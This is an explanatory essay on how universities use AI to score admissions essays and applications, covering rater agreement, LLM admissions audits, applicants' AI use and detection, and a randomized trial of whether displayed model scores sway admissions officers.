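On essays that several people had rated, admissions officers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with each other, but 0.60 with the model's scores. For the better-trained research assistants, the figures were 0.69 and 0.74. A model can agree with raters more than they agree with each other without judging essays better than they do.

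Suppose four essays deserve the scores below on a 12-point scale, and a useless model gives every essay a 7.

| Essay | Deserved score | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

The two readers' scores differ by four points on every essay. The model's scores differ from reader 1's by an average of 2.5 points and from reader 2's by 1.5, so they are closer to each reader's scores than the readers' scores are to each other. Averaging the two readers' scores gives every essay exactly the score it deserves. If the university replaced reader 2 with the model, the two scores for each essay would be closer on average, but averaging them would wrongly rank C above B.

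Language models distinguish between essays, but training pulls their scores towards the middle. If half the readers would give an essay 11 and the other half 5, a model trained to minimise squared error will predict 8, a score none of them would give. If readers' errors are independent and a single reader's reliability is below 0.5, even giving every essay the mean score would match one reader's scores more closely, in average squared difference, than a second reader's scores would.

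Correlations would expose a model that gave every essay a 7, because its scores wouldn't rise and fall with the readers'. But they also favour a model that predicts the average opinion. If one reader has reliability r, a model that perfectly predicts the average of many readers will have a correlation of √r with that reader, which is higher than r unless r is 0 or 1. With a reliability of 0.28, that correlation is 0.53. With the average of two such readers, it is 0.66. Lira and colleagues' 0.60 lies between the two, about where a good predictor of officers' average opinion should be. The graduation data only partly show whether that opinion is right.

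### Virginia Tech and North Carolina

Virginia Tech introduced a model of this kind for students applying to start in autumn 2026. Previously, two people scored each essay, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points on a 12-point scale. Now, according to Virginia Tech, one person and the model score each essay, and a second person reads it if the scores differ by more than two points. The university says in its *FAQs* that the model only confirms the human reader's score and that people make all final admissions decisions. Louis Hickman, a psychologist who worked on Lira and colleagues' study, leads the research team.

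The main benefit is saving time. Gecker reports that applicants submit four short essays each, that a person takes about two minutes to read one, and that the university expects to save at least 8,000 hours. With 57,622 applications, having one fewer person read each essay would save about 7,700 hours, which is close to the university's estimate. The actual saving also depends on how often essays need an extra reader under the new system compared with the old one.

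The university says that it lowered the limit from four points to two "to ensure the highest levels of accuracy". But the two limits are not directly comparable, because a model's scores can be closer to readers' scores than readers' scores are to each other. In the table, the model's score would trigger another reading of essay A if reader 1 had given it 11, but not if reader 2 had given it 7, although both scores are two points from what the essay deserves. A model that avoids extreme scores will flag unusually high or low scores whether they are right or wrong, and it will often fail to flag a strong essay that a reader has marked as average.

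Virginia Tech could find out whether its model does this by comparing the spread of the model's scores with the spread of its readers' scores. The university says its researchers tested the model for accuracy and fairness over three years, but its announcement and FAQs, which predate the first admissions cycle, give no figures for agreement, errors or differences between groups. To judge the new system, outsiders would need to know how often the model prompted another reading, which applicants this affected, and whether the second human reader agreed with the model or the first reader.

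The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill has used automated scoring for longer but said less about it. It has used Project Essay Grade, a commercial scoring engine, since 2019, according to The Daily Tar Heel's *Documents reveal UNC admissions has used AI to review grammar and writing* (2025). The student newspaper had earlier obtained the 2022–23 guidelines for application readers, which describe automatic scores for writing quality (*UNC uses AI in admissions review process, documents show how*, 2025). EdScoop reports that the scores run from one to four.

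After the newspaper's reports drew criticism, the university updated its admissions website. According to ABC11's *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges*, the university now states there that trained people evaluate every application and a member of the admissions committee makes the final decision. Virginia Tech uses its model to check a person's score, whereas North Carolina uses its engine to measure only an essay's grammar and style. That makes the engine's purpose easier to understand, but grammar and style are also what applicants can most easily improve with a chatbot.

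Other universities advertise that they don't use such tools. The University of Southern California says in *Humanizing the Admission Process* that its review is entirely human and that staff don't even use AI to calculate grades or summarise files. North Carolina Central University told ABC11 that it uses no AI at any point in admissions.

### Asking a model to admit or reject

Universities say that people make their final decisions, but researchers have tested what would happen if language models made them. For *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) invented 30,000 applicants whose grades, test scores, activities and family circumstances were related roughly as they are among real applicants. They asked four openly available models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), to act as admissions committee members at 60 American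 colleges.

In 4.8 million prompts, the models replied only "admit" or "reject". In another 240,000, they also had to justify the decision briefly. The researchers then estimated how much each characteristic changed an applicant's odds of admission, with academic performance and the college's selectivity held constant. Llama rejected nearly every applicant when it gave no reasons, so the table excludes it.

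| Odds of admission multiplied by | Gemma | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First in family to attend college, decision only | 1.89 | 5.75 | 10.30 |
| First in family to attend college, with reasons | 1.38 | 3.54 | 7.22 |
| Application fee waiver, decision only | 2.25 | 2.04 | 1.86 |
| Application fee waiver, with reasons | 3.67 | 1.70 | 2.10 |
| Academic performance one fifth of the pool higher, decision only | 2.73 | 2.94 | 2.45 |
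| Academic performance one fifth of the pool higher, with reasons | 2.74 | 1.58 | 2.08 |

If an applicant would otherwise have a 10% chance of admission under Qwen, being the first in their family to attend college raises it to 53%. This is about the same effect as moving up 2.5 quintiles in academic performance. Under Gemma, the same applicant's chance rises only to 17%. A university's choice between these models would therefore affect how much it favours first-generation applicants, even if it made that choice based on cost or speed.

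Asking the models for reasons changed many individual decisions. Llama began admitting applicants at plausible rates. The models often reversed rejections of disadvantaged applicants, and all except Gemma tended to withdraw more offers from advantaged ones. Nghiem and colleagues report mixed effects on the preference for poorer applicants, although their abstract says that giving reasons amplifies it. The advantage for first-generation applicants shrank in all three models in the table, while the advantage for those with fee waivers grew in two and shrank in one.

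In their explanations, the models also treated the absence of hardship as a weakness. The researchers used another language model to label 60,000 explanations. For applicants who were not the first in their family to attend college, nearly half of the explanations counted this against them. Holistic review lets readers give credit for overcoming obstacles, but it doesn't normally treat having educated parents as a fault. The labels describe only the reasons the models wrote, which may not reflect what actually affected their decisions.

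Small changes in the instructions also had large effects. At the least selective group of colleges, Gemma admitted 74% of applicants when the prompt gave only a range for the college's acceptance rate, but 33% when it gave the exact rate. Mistral admitted over 40% of applicants even at colleges that accept fewer than 15%.

The invented applications had no essays or recommendation letters. The researchers also ran compressed versions of models released in 2024, which were small even then, and universities can now use much more capable ones. The preferences in the table may therefore not apply to a tool that a university buys in 2026, but the audit's method would still work. A university could run its past applications through a tool twice, changing only whether the applicant has a fee waiver, and count how many results change.

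### Identical files, different scores

Nghiem and colleagues set their models to choose the most probable next word every time, so the same prompt should always have produced the same answer. Many commercial tools instead let the model pick each word at random from several likely ones, as language models usually do, so the same file may get a 7 one time and an 8 another.

For *Humanless Resources* (2026), the charity Privacy International tested whether software used in hiring, not admissions, scores identical CVs consistently. Investigators created ten identical job listings on each of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, and invented ten candidates with the same CV. They sent one candidate to each listing, then all ten to a single listing, and repeated the test with a second job. Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores, and on Talenteria the gaps were large enough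 to decide whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected.

Admissions offices could run the same test on any tool that gives each applicant a score. A fine-tuned scorer like Lira and colleagues' normally gives an essay the same score each time, so the score changes only when developers retrain the model. Retrained versions of their models agreed closely, with average correlations between 0.90 and 0.98 depending on the quality being scored and the kind of rater. A university that prefers a general chat model can score each essay several times and average the results, for the same reason it might average several human readers' scores.

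Privacy International also found that both platforms scored a generic CV written by ChatGPT higher than one written by a person, although the generic CV didn't name the candidate's employers or universities. ChatGPT had based it on the job advertisement's wording. An essay scorer that rewards a university's own vocabulary could have the same weakness.

### When applicants use AI to write

The best evidence on applicants' use of AI comes from one American master's programme in public policy. Isley and colleagues studied 7,462 applications from 2020 to 2025, each with five essays. They used GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, and counted an essay only if GPTZero classified it with high confidence as mostly written by AI. Before ChatGPT, the detector flagged almost no essays. By 2025, 56% of applicants had sent at least one flagged essay, although every applicant had signed a statement that they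 hadn't used generative AI. The share was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones.

Studies of earlier years and other kinds of applicants report lower figures. In *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, Hagemann (2026) examined 1,000 personal statements from the 2023–24 cycle at an American medical school. The detector rated 12.3% of them as more likely than not to involve AI, compared with 2.7% of statements written before ChatGPT's release.

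Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, estimated the share of AI-like text in essays submitted to a selective American university. In the 2023–24 cycle, the average was 10% for applicants with fee waivers and 8% for other applicants. Their method also gave estimates of about 3% to 5% for essays from before ChatGPT was available, so the true share of AI text was probably lower than estimated.

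By the measures Isley and colleagues used, AI greatly improved the essays' grammar, style and clarity, especially among international applicants, and improved their content less. This makes essays less useful as evidence, because good prose is a weaker sign of how well an applicant writes without help and because essays become harder to tell apart. Lee and colleagues found that vocabulary and sentence complexity had once differed between richer and poorer applicants, and between successful and unsuccessful ones, but that these differences had largely disappeared by 2024. Some of this convergence began before ChatGPT.

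Readers' scores also become less reliable when essays differ less, as they do on a shortlist. If AI halved the variance between applicants, a reliability of 0.5 would fall to 0.33, even if readers were just as careful as before.

### The penalty for seeming to use AI

Applicants who used AI don't seem to have gained an advantage from their better essays. At the public policy programme, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7 percentage point lower chance of admission in 2023 and 2024. After adjusting for hundreds of other application details, Isley and colleagues found a difference of 1.5 points per essay, or about 3.5 points for a typical applicant who used AI. When they compared essays of similar quality, the difference rose to 2.6 points per essay, or 6 points for a typical applicant who used AI. These applicants may still have differed from others in ways that the files don't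 record.

The officers had no detection software, so the researchers tested whether officers could recognise AI writing on their own. The detector classified as human about 70% of the essays that officers thought were probably human, and flagged about 68% of those they thought were probably AI. After adjusting for quality and for whether the detector had flagged the essay, the researchers found that officers rated essays they considered "very likely AI" about half a point lower on a six-point scale than those they considered "very likely human". Once the researchers accounted for suspicion, whether AI had written the essay made no detectable difference to its rating. Applicants whose writing resembles a chatbot's may therefore receive lower ratings even if they didn't use one.

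The penalty may also be larger for poorer applicants. Lee and colleagues compared applicants with similar grades, test scores and school backgrounds. An estimated AI share of 13% was associated with 11% lower odds of success for applicants without fee waivers and 22% lower odds for applicants with them. A 22% reduction in odds would turn a 12% chance into one just under 10%. Applicants with fee waivers also used AI more heavily, perhaps because they had less access to tutors and essay coaches.

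The gap in admission rates between applicants with and without fee waivers grew from 10.7 to 14.0 percentage points, but Lee and colleagues don't conclude that AI caused the increase. The Supreme Court had also just ended race-conscious admissions, and the two groups' results had begun to diverge in 2022. Applicants who relied heavily on AI may have written weaker essays for reasons that the researchers' measures of vocabulary and sentence length don't capture. At the medical school, Hagemann found no relationship between apparent AI use and whether applicants got interviews or offers. But only 93 of the applicants in that year's sample got an offer, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

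### How universities have responded

Many institutions have no formal policy on applicants' use of AI, according to Isley and colleagues. Others have banned it. For the 2023–24 cycle, the service that handles most American medical school applications required applicants to certify that their essays were not the product of AI. North Carolina also expects applicants to write their own essays, though it uses software to score them. The public policy programme's experience suggests that a signed pledge that isn't enforced doesn't stop most applicants from using AI.

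Schools could use detectors to enforce a ban, but a detector's mistakes matter more when judging an individual applicant than when making an estimate for the whole pool. The medical school received 5,055 applications in 2023–24. If the error rate had stayed at 2.7%, running the detector on every personal statement would have wrongly flagged up to about 136 applicants, roughly a fifth of everyone flagged. Hagemann advises against using detectors on individual applications.

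In Isley and colleagues' test, the language model gave lower scores to the essays that officers most suspected of being AI-written, but it marked them down less than the officers did. At a university where a person and a model both score essays, those that look AI-written could therefore lead to more disagreements and more second readings. A model trained on older essays may also have learned to treat polished prose as a sign of a strong applicant, although applicants can now get that polish from a chatbot.

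In 2025, the National Association for College Admission Counseling added a section to its ethics guide asking colleges to use AI transparently and fairly. Some institutions have gone further and changed their admissions processes. Caltech uses recorded interviews to test whether applicants can explain the research they submit, and the public policy programme overhauled its process after seeing Isley and colleagues' results. A university that wants to know how well applicants write could ask for a short piece written under supervision. If it mainly wants to know about their circumstances, it could ask direct questions and stop scoring the prose.

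## Are admissions officers swayed by the score they are shown?

Universities that score applications with a model usually leave the decision to staff, so an unreliable score harms an applicant only if it changes what staff decide. Lee and colleagues tested whether scores do this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, using real decisions on 19,545 applications to a highly selective American university in the 2021–22 cycle. They found little evidence that a higher score helped an applicant get in. Very few applicants were admitted, which makes this finding less conclusive. The trial also did not test whether scores make officers more consistent with one another.

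### Where the score came from

Before the pandemic, the university's admissions office sorted applications into three pools, mainly by standardised test scores, and read the top pool first. The model grew out of an effort to replace that rule. *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims, 2023) describes that effort, using applications from 2019–20. In a sample held back from training, the old rule's top pool contained 57% of applicants and 82.5% of those who were eventually admitted. A pool of the same size chosen by the model contained 91.9% of those admitted. Staff read every file, whichever pool it was in.

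The score, a decile from 1 to 10, was meant to be a rough guide. Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims warn that an applicant in pool 10 is not necessarily stronger than one in pool 9, because the model had no access to recommendation letters, transcripts or the college's own essay questions. They also say only a randomised trial could show how the model affects decisions.

### Two models and a random draw

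To test whether scores sway admissions officers, Lee and colleagues used predictive multiplicity, the tendency of equally accurate models to score the same person differently. The simplest trial would have raised or lowered some applicants' scores at random, but a university could hardly justify having officers judge real people with the help of scores it knew to be false.

Model 1 was trained on the 2020–21 cycle, and model 2 on both 2019–20 and 2020–21. On early applications from 2021–22, model 1 had an AUC of 0.81 and model 2 had an AUC of 0.82. Model 2's older data could have been out of date, so its slight advantage might not have lasted, and neither model was clearly the better choice.

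A random draw then determined which model's score officers saw beside each application in the regular round. They saw model 1's score on 9,765 applications and model 2's on 9,780, without knowing which model had produced each score.

This is easier to defend than showing false scores because the university could reasonably have used either model for everyone. A university that picks one model makes an equally arbitrary choice but learns nothing about its effects. An ethics board approved the study, and the admissions office wanted to know how much the scores influenced its staff.

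The design still carried some risk, because officers saw the lower score for about half of the applicants on whom the models disagreed, and nobody knew beforehand how much this would matter. Model 2 also scored under-represented minority and first-generation applicants about half a decile higher, on average, than model 1. If officers had followed the scores closely, the choice of training years could have changed the make-up of the class.

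### Isolating the effect of the score

Lee and colleagues measure what they call algorithmic sensitivity, which an earlier version of the paper called algorithmic reliance:

algorithmic sensitivity = average of (Y if officers see the higher score − Y if officers see the lower score)

Y is 1 if the applicant gets in and 0 if not. If 40% of applicants would get in when officers see the higher score and 30% when they see the lower one, sensitivity is 10 percentage points. A negative figure would mean that officers admit fewer applicants when they see the higher score. Measuring sensitivity doesn't require knowing which applicants deserved a place.

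Nobody can observe how officers would judge the same applicant under two different scores, but applicants who got an 8 from model 1 and a 5 from model 2 allow a fair comparison. Chance alone determined which score officers saw, so those shown with an 8 and those shown with a 5 should be alike in every other respect, including qualities that neither model could detect. If their admission rates differ by more than chance would explain, the displayed score caused the difference. Comparing all applicants shown with an 8 to all those shown with a 5 wouldn't isolate the score's effect, because the first group probably had better grades and stronger activities too.

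The researchers made this comparison separately for applicants whom model 1 scored higher and those whom model 2 scored higher, then averaged the two results, weighted by group size. If they had compared all the files showing model 1's score with all those showing model 2's, any advantage from a higher score would have cancelled out, because each model gave the higher score in about half of the disagreements.

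The models put 14,305 applicants (73.2%) in different deciles. The average gap was 1.49 deciles across the whole sample, or about 2 deciles among those whose scores differed.

| | Applicants | Admission rate, higher score displayed | Admission rate, lower score displayed | Difference in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 scored higher | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | 0.29 (0.48) |
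| Model 2 scored higher | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | 0.56 (0.46) |
| All disagreements | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% | 0.42 (0.33) |

Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points. If scores had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 21% of the time (p = 0.21).

The other 5,240 applicants provide a check on the method. Both models gave each of them the same score, so the draw could not change what officers saw. Admission rates in the two groups differed by 0.34 percentage points, well within the range expected by chance.

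### Larger gaps and different groups

If officers were following the score, a gap of four deciles should affect decisions more than a gap of one. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of displaying the higher score. For applicants whom model 1 scored higher, the paper's effects have the wrong sign under its own definition, so the figures here come from its reported admission rates.

| Gap in deciles | Applicants | Model 1 scored higher | Model 2 scored higher |
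|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.1 | +1.4 |
| 3 | 2,213 | +3.7 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 1,156 | −2.8 | +3.7 |
| 5 | 462 | −3.8 | −4.7 |
| 6 | 164 | +2.4 | 0.0 |

Three of the twelve estimates are statistically significant: the +3.7 at a gap of three, the +3.7 at a gap of four and the −4.7 at a gap of five. Lee and colleagues see no consistent pattern, and correcting the signs doesn't make the estimates rise steadily. The estimates for large gaps also depend on very few people. Only 12 applicants with a five-decile gap got in, and officers had seen the lower score for 11 of them.

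The corrected figures leave some doubt about the middle of the table. Combining all gaps of two deciles or more gives a rise of about 1.1 points, with a standard error of about 0.4, which would normally count as statistically significant. Combining only gaps of four or more gives a fall of about 0.7 points, with a standard error of about 0.8. An analyst who chose the cutoff after seeing the results could support either conclusion. A new trial could settle this by setting the cutoff in advance.

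The researchers also checked applicants who had a 9 or 10 from at least one model, because the score might matter more for people with a realistic chance of admission. Of these applicants, 3,561 had scores that differed, and about 9% of those were admitted. The reported admission rates imply that showing the higher score raised their chances by about 0.5 percentage points, although the paper reports this as a fall. The standard error is about one percentage point, so this estimate is less precise than the one for the full sample.

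None of the estimates for demographic groups was statistically significant. The effect was 0.6 points for men and almost zero for women. It was largest for under-represented minority applicants, at 1.6 points, but only 1,740 of them had differing scores. The 95% confidence interval for that group is roughly −0.9 to 4.0 points, so the effect on them could still be considerable.

### How large an effect could the trial have missed?

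Across all disagreements, the 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about −0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Lee and colleagues conclude that their data rule out substantial sensitivity, and an effect much above one point is indeed unlikely.

However, one percentage point is a lot at a university this selective. Only 4.0% of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so a rise of 1.1 points would increase their chances by about a quarter, and the central estimate of 0.42 points would increase them by about a tenth. For the roughly 7,150 applicants whose lower score was shown, 0.42 points amounts to about 30 places, while the university admitted about 1,060 people in total. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.9 points, so it could easily have missed one half that size.

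When the number of places is fixed, an applicant who gets in because of a high score takes a place from someone else. The trial measured the advantage of a higher score over a lower one, so its estimate can't be used to predict how many more people would get in if everyone's score went up.

### Why applicants with high scores still get in more often

Admission rates rose steadily with the displayed score, whichever model had produced it. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the scores are "consequential inputs" to decisions, but the same pattern would appear if officers never looked at the scores. The models learned to predict admission from the same grades, courses and activities that officers read about in the file, so an applicant with an outstanding record will tend to get both a 10 and an offer.

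The random draw separates these explanations. If the displayed score strongly influenced decisions, applicants should do clearly better when officers see the higher of their two scores. They did only slightly better, and possibly no better. Most of the relationship between scores and offers therefore seems to come from information that both the models and the officers had.

### Did officers ignore the score or use it carefully?

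Officers may have given the score little weight. They had the whole file, including letters that the models could not use, and the university had presented the score only as a rough guide. If so, the university could stop displaying the score without changing many decisions.

Alternatively, officers may have used the score but discounted it when it didn't fit the rest of the file. An officer who saw a 5 beside an impressive application might have reread it and found the strengths that earned it an 8 from the other model. In that case, the score could prompt closer reading, and without it staff might overlook some applicants.

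Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't distinguish between these explanations. They measured how displaying a score affected the final decision, whether or not an officer paid attention to it. The average effect could also be close to zero if some officers followed the score and others resisted it.

Other universities might see larger effects, because the officers in this trial were experienced, had wide discretion and saw only one number. At Virginia Tech, by contrast, a large enough gap between the model's essay score and the reader's automatically brings in another reader. A language model that explains its score could also be more persuasive than a decile. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, warns that a display can anchor reviewers on a score or make unsupported reasons look authoritative.

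The trial also can't show whether the scores were fair. If training on past decisions had led both models to place applicants from obscure schools two deciles too low, comparing the two displays would not reveal the problem.

### Did the scores make officers agree more?

The trial does not directly show whether seeing a score affects how often officers agree, because officers saw a score on every file and the researchers did not measure agreement between officers. Officers can also be sensitive to the score and still agree with each other. Suppose an applicant has an 8 from one model and a 5 from the other. Two officers could both rate the applicant higher when shown the 8, yet agree whenever they see the same score.

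| How the officers respond | With 8 displayed | With 5 displayed | Average sensitivity | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both follow the score | Both admit | Both reject | 100 points | Always |
| Both ignore it and like the applicant | Both admit | Both admit | 0 | Always |
| Both ignore it, and only A likes the applicant | Only A admits | Only A admits | 0 | Never |
| A follows it and B does the opposite | Only A admits | Only B admits | 0 | Never |

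When officers' sensitivity to the score is zero, they may agree with one another completely or not at all. Complete agreement can also come from officers copying the score, but then an applicant's result depends entirely on which model the university happened to choose. A university that hopes a score will reduce noise is often hoping that it will sway officers at least a little.

To find out whether scores narrow the differences between officers, a trial would need another group of applications with no score displayed. Two officers would read each file in a random sample from each group, without seeing each other's recommendations. If pairs disagreed less often when shown a score, the score would have reduced the variation between officers.

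Such a trial would be feasible for a large admissions office. If officers disagreed on 20% of files without a score and 15% with one, about 900 double-read files in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At a university that admits 5% of applicants, almost any two officers would agree to reject many of the files, so the sample should consist mostly of stronger and borderline applicants. Officers could also rate files on a scale, which would let the researchers compare intraclass correlations.

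The researchers should also show the two officers different scores on some files, with one seeing model 1's score and the other model 2's. If agreement improved only when both officers saw the same score, the improvement would come from copying that score. If agreement also improved when the scores differed, seeing a score might be prompting officers to read more carefully.

Withholding an advisory score shouldn't raise serious ethical objections, since officers would still read the whole file. A university could also run the test on past applications, though officers may read less carefully when nothing depends on the result. The US National Institutes of Health did something similar in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, where reviewers rescored real grant applications both in their original form and with the applicant's identity removed.

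Existing trials in medical admissions don't necessarily test whether seeing a score sways reviewers. New York University's medical school trained a model on more than 14,000 past applications, then compared its assessments with human reviews of new applicants, according to *AI will now read your medical school application*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges. The assessments did not affect decisions during the trial, so it did not test what happens when reviewers see them.

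Some hiring studies have included a comparison group without scores. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) randomly determined whether professional assessors saw AI scores for applicants for a web developer job. Assessors who saw applicants' names but no scores rated women substantially lower than men. The gap disappeared when assessors also saw the scores. A trial that showed scores to every assessor could have missed this effect. In *Better Together* (2025), every candidate completed an AI interview but only some recruiters saw the resulting report, which separates the effect of seeing the report from that of the interview.

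The closest existing model for an admissions trial is a study of a competitive teaching fellowship in Ghana. Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025), in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, had evaluators grade the essays in 697 applications, some without help and some with a suggested grade from GPT-4. A second evaluator graded 101 of the applications under the same condition as the first, so agreement between evaluators can be compared with and without AI.

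Evaluators in the assisted group also recorded their own grade before they saw GPT-4's, then entered a final one. When their first grade differed from GPT-4's, their final grade still differed from it more than 80% of the time. Recording both grades could help explain the admissions result, because it shows whether officers reconsider when they see a conflicting score. But people may be reluctant to change a grade they have already entered, and admissions officers normally see the score beside the file from the start. An admissions trial could test whether recording a first grade makes officers harder to sway by asking only a random half of them for one.

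## When does AI advice narrow disagreement between decision-makers, and when does it widen it?

AI advice narrows disagreement between decision-makers when they all rely on it to a similar degree. If some follow the advice and others ignore it, disagreement can widen, especially when the advice differs from what most of them would have decided. The admissions trial couldn't test this, because officers saw a score on every file. Researchers have measured the effect in property valuation and medicine, and court records show how unevenly professionals use the scores they see.

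### A simple model of advice

Suppose a reader who would rate an applicant h without help sees an AI rating, a, and gives it a weight, w, between 0 and 1:

final rating = (1 − w)h + wa

A reader who would have given a 6, sees an 8 and gives it a weight of 0.5 ends up at 7. Other readers will give the same advice more weight or less. If a reader's weight doesn't depend on h, the variance between readers after they see the advice is:

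variance = σ² × E[(1 − w)²] + (a − μ)² × Var(w)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the readers' unaided ratings of this applicant, E is the average across readers, and Var(w) is the variance of their weights. The first term is what remains of the readers' original differences, and it shrinks as they rely more on the AI. The second is a new difference between readers who moved towards the AI's rating and readers who didn't. It is zero if everyone gives the AI the same weight, and it grows with the square of the distance between the AI's rating and the readers' average.

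Suppose unaided ratings average 6 with a variance of 1, and half of the readers ignore the AI while the other half give it a weight of 0.8. Then E[(1 − w)²] is (1 + 0.04)/2 = 0.52 and Var(w) is 0.16. The last column shows what would happen if every reader gave the AI the average weight of 0.4.

| AI's rating | Variance, half ignore it and half give it 0.8 | Variance, everyone gives it 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
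| 6 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 1.16 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 1.96 | 0.36 |

When only some readers follow the AI's advice, it increases disagreement if the AI's rating is more than √3, or about 1.7, points from the readers' average. For example, when the AI gives a 9, the readers who follow it average 8.4, while the others still average 6.

A university could easily miss that AI advice had widened disagreement on some files. If the AI matched the readers' average on 90% of files and was three points away on the other 10%, the average variance in readers' scores would fall from 1 to 0.66, even though the variance on that 10% had nearly doubled. Those files would probably include many of the unusual applicants.

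In practice, how much weight a reader gives the AI's advice may also depend on the reader's own rating. Suppose two readers would give an applicant 5 and 7, and the AI gives an 8. If the second reader takes this as confirmation and moves to 8 while the first dismisses it, the gap grows from two points to three. If the first reader moves to 7 and the second stays at 7, the gap disappears. The effect on disagreement therefore depends on which readers respond to the advice as well as how many do.

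### Experiments that measured agreement

Most experiments on advice measure whether people take it or whether it makes them more accurate. In *(De)Noise*, Grgić-Hlača, Ali and colleagues (2024) also measured whether it makes people agree with one another. They asked 643 Americans to estimate the prices of the same 30 Manhattan apartments and then review their estimates. One group reviewed them without help, and another saw a statistical model's predictions, which were off by about $143,000 on average.

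People who reviewed their price estimates alone changed 29% of them, and the estimates came no closer to one another. People who saw the model's predictions changed 67% of theirs. Their estimates ended up about $122,000 closer to the average participant's estimate and about $105,000 closer to the real listing prices.

The advice did less to increase agreement when it was often wrong. In a pilot study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues using the COMPAS data on American defendants, advice that was right only 58% of the time had no significant effect on consistency, because it increased agreement on some cases and reduced it on others. Agreement usually fell when people had been right at first and wrong advice changed some of their minds. If ten people all make the correct prediction and wrong advice persuades four to switch, the share of pairs who agree falls from 100% to 47%.

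The participants were not property experts, and apartments have a known price, whereas admissions decisions have no agreed right answer. Professionals may gain less from advice because they make fewer errors without it.

Some professionals agree more when they have AI advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compared pathologists' diagnoses with and without AI, using Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters. Agreement rose from 0.55 to 0.76 with AI. The largest gain, from 0.37 to 0.62, was on frozen sections, which pathologists examine while the patient is still in surgery. The pathologists' accuracy also improved, and their average confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10.

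In *iSight* (2026), pathologists rated stained tissue samples on their own, then could revise their ratings after seeing an AI's answers. Their agreement rose from 0.63 to 0.70. In a second comparison, where they agreed more to begin with, it rose only from 0.74 to 0.76. Accuracy in the first comparison also improved, to between 56% and 70% depending on the feature rated. This design can't fully separate the AI's effect from that of a second look, although a second look alone did not increase agreement about apartment prices.

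### Agreement without accuracy

When readers all rely on the same mistaken AI rating, they can agree more while becoming less accurate. Suppose an applicant deserves a 7, and readers' unaided ratings average 7 with a variance of 1. The AI rates the applicant 5, and each reader's final rating puts a weight of 0.8 on the AI's rating and 0.2 on their own. The variance between readers falls to 0.04, but their average rating falls to 5.4 and the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.6.

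AI advice can increase agreement without clearly improving accuracy, as a study of sleep recordings found. Specialists often disagree when marking arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep. One recent study put their intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement, at 0.41. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) found that AI assistance made scorers less variable, apparently by moving them towards the standard used to train the AI. There was no detectable improvement when their scoring was measured against a separate consensus standard. Similarly, a university that trained a model on its past decisions could draw its application readers closer to those decisions and mistake their greater agreement for better judgement.

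Shared errors also weaken committees. Suppose that readers and the AI are equally accurate and make independent errors with a variance of 1. If readers give the AI's rating half the weight, each becomes more accurate, but they all share half of the AI's error, which averaging their ratings can't remove. The table shows the mean squared error of the committee's average.

| Number of readers | No AI | Every reader sees the AI's rating | Readers don't see it, but it counts as one more rating |
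|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

With four readers, showing everyone the AI's rating makes the committee's average less accurate than using no AI. The committee does best if the readers work without the AI and the university adds the AI's rating at the end. An AI that was much more accurate than the readers would help a committee of four even if everyone saw its rating. When many universities use the same model, they also share its errors.

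Researchers can test whether people are judging advice or copying it by giving them some bad advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) randomly assigned clinicians to one of three AI systems, analysed cases with good and poor advice separately, and compared the clinicians' decisions with what would have happened if they had always followed the AI. In a similar experiment on admissions, admissions readers who moved towards poor advice as readily as towards good advice would probably be copying it.

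### How judges use risk scores

American courts provide much of the evidence on how professionals use scores in real decisions. Many courts score defendants on their risk of reoffending or missing a hearing, but judges usually make the final decision. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed this research and concluded that the scores, which judges often override, have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

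In 2011, Kentucky began recommending that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money bail. In a policy brief, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) show that some judges followed the recommendation for more than 70% of these defendants and others almost never did. The median was 37%. In Virginia, a risk tool identifies non-violent offenders who could receive a lighter alternative to prison or jail. The strictest judges chose an alternative for about 20% of the offenders it identified, and the most lenient for almost 70%.

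These ranges show that judges can still differ greatly when they all receive the same kind of advice. They don't show whether the differences were larger or smaller before the advice, and some of the differences may reflect local conditions, such as a lack of alternatives to jail.

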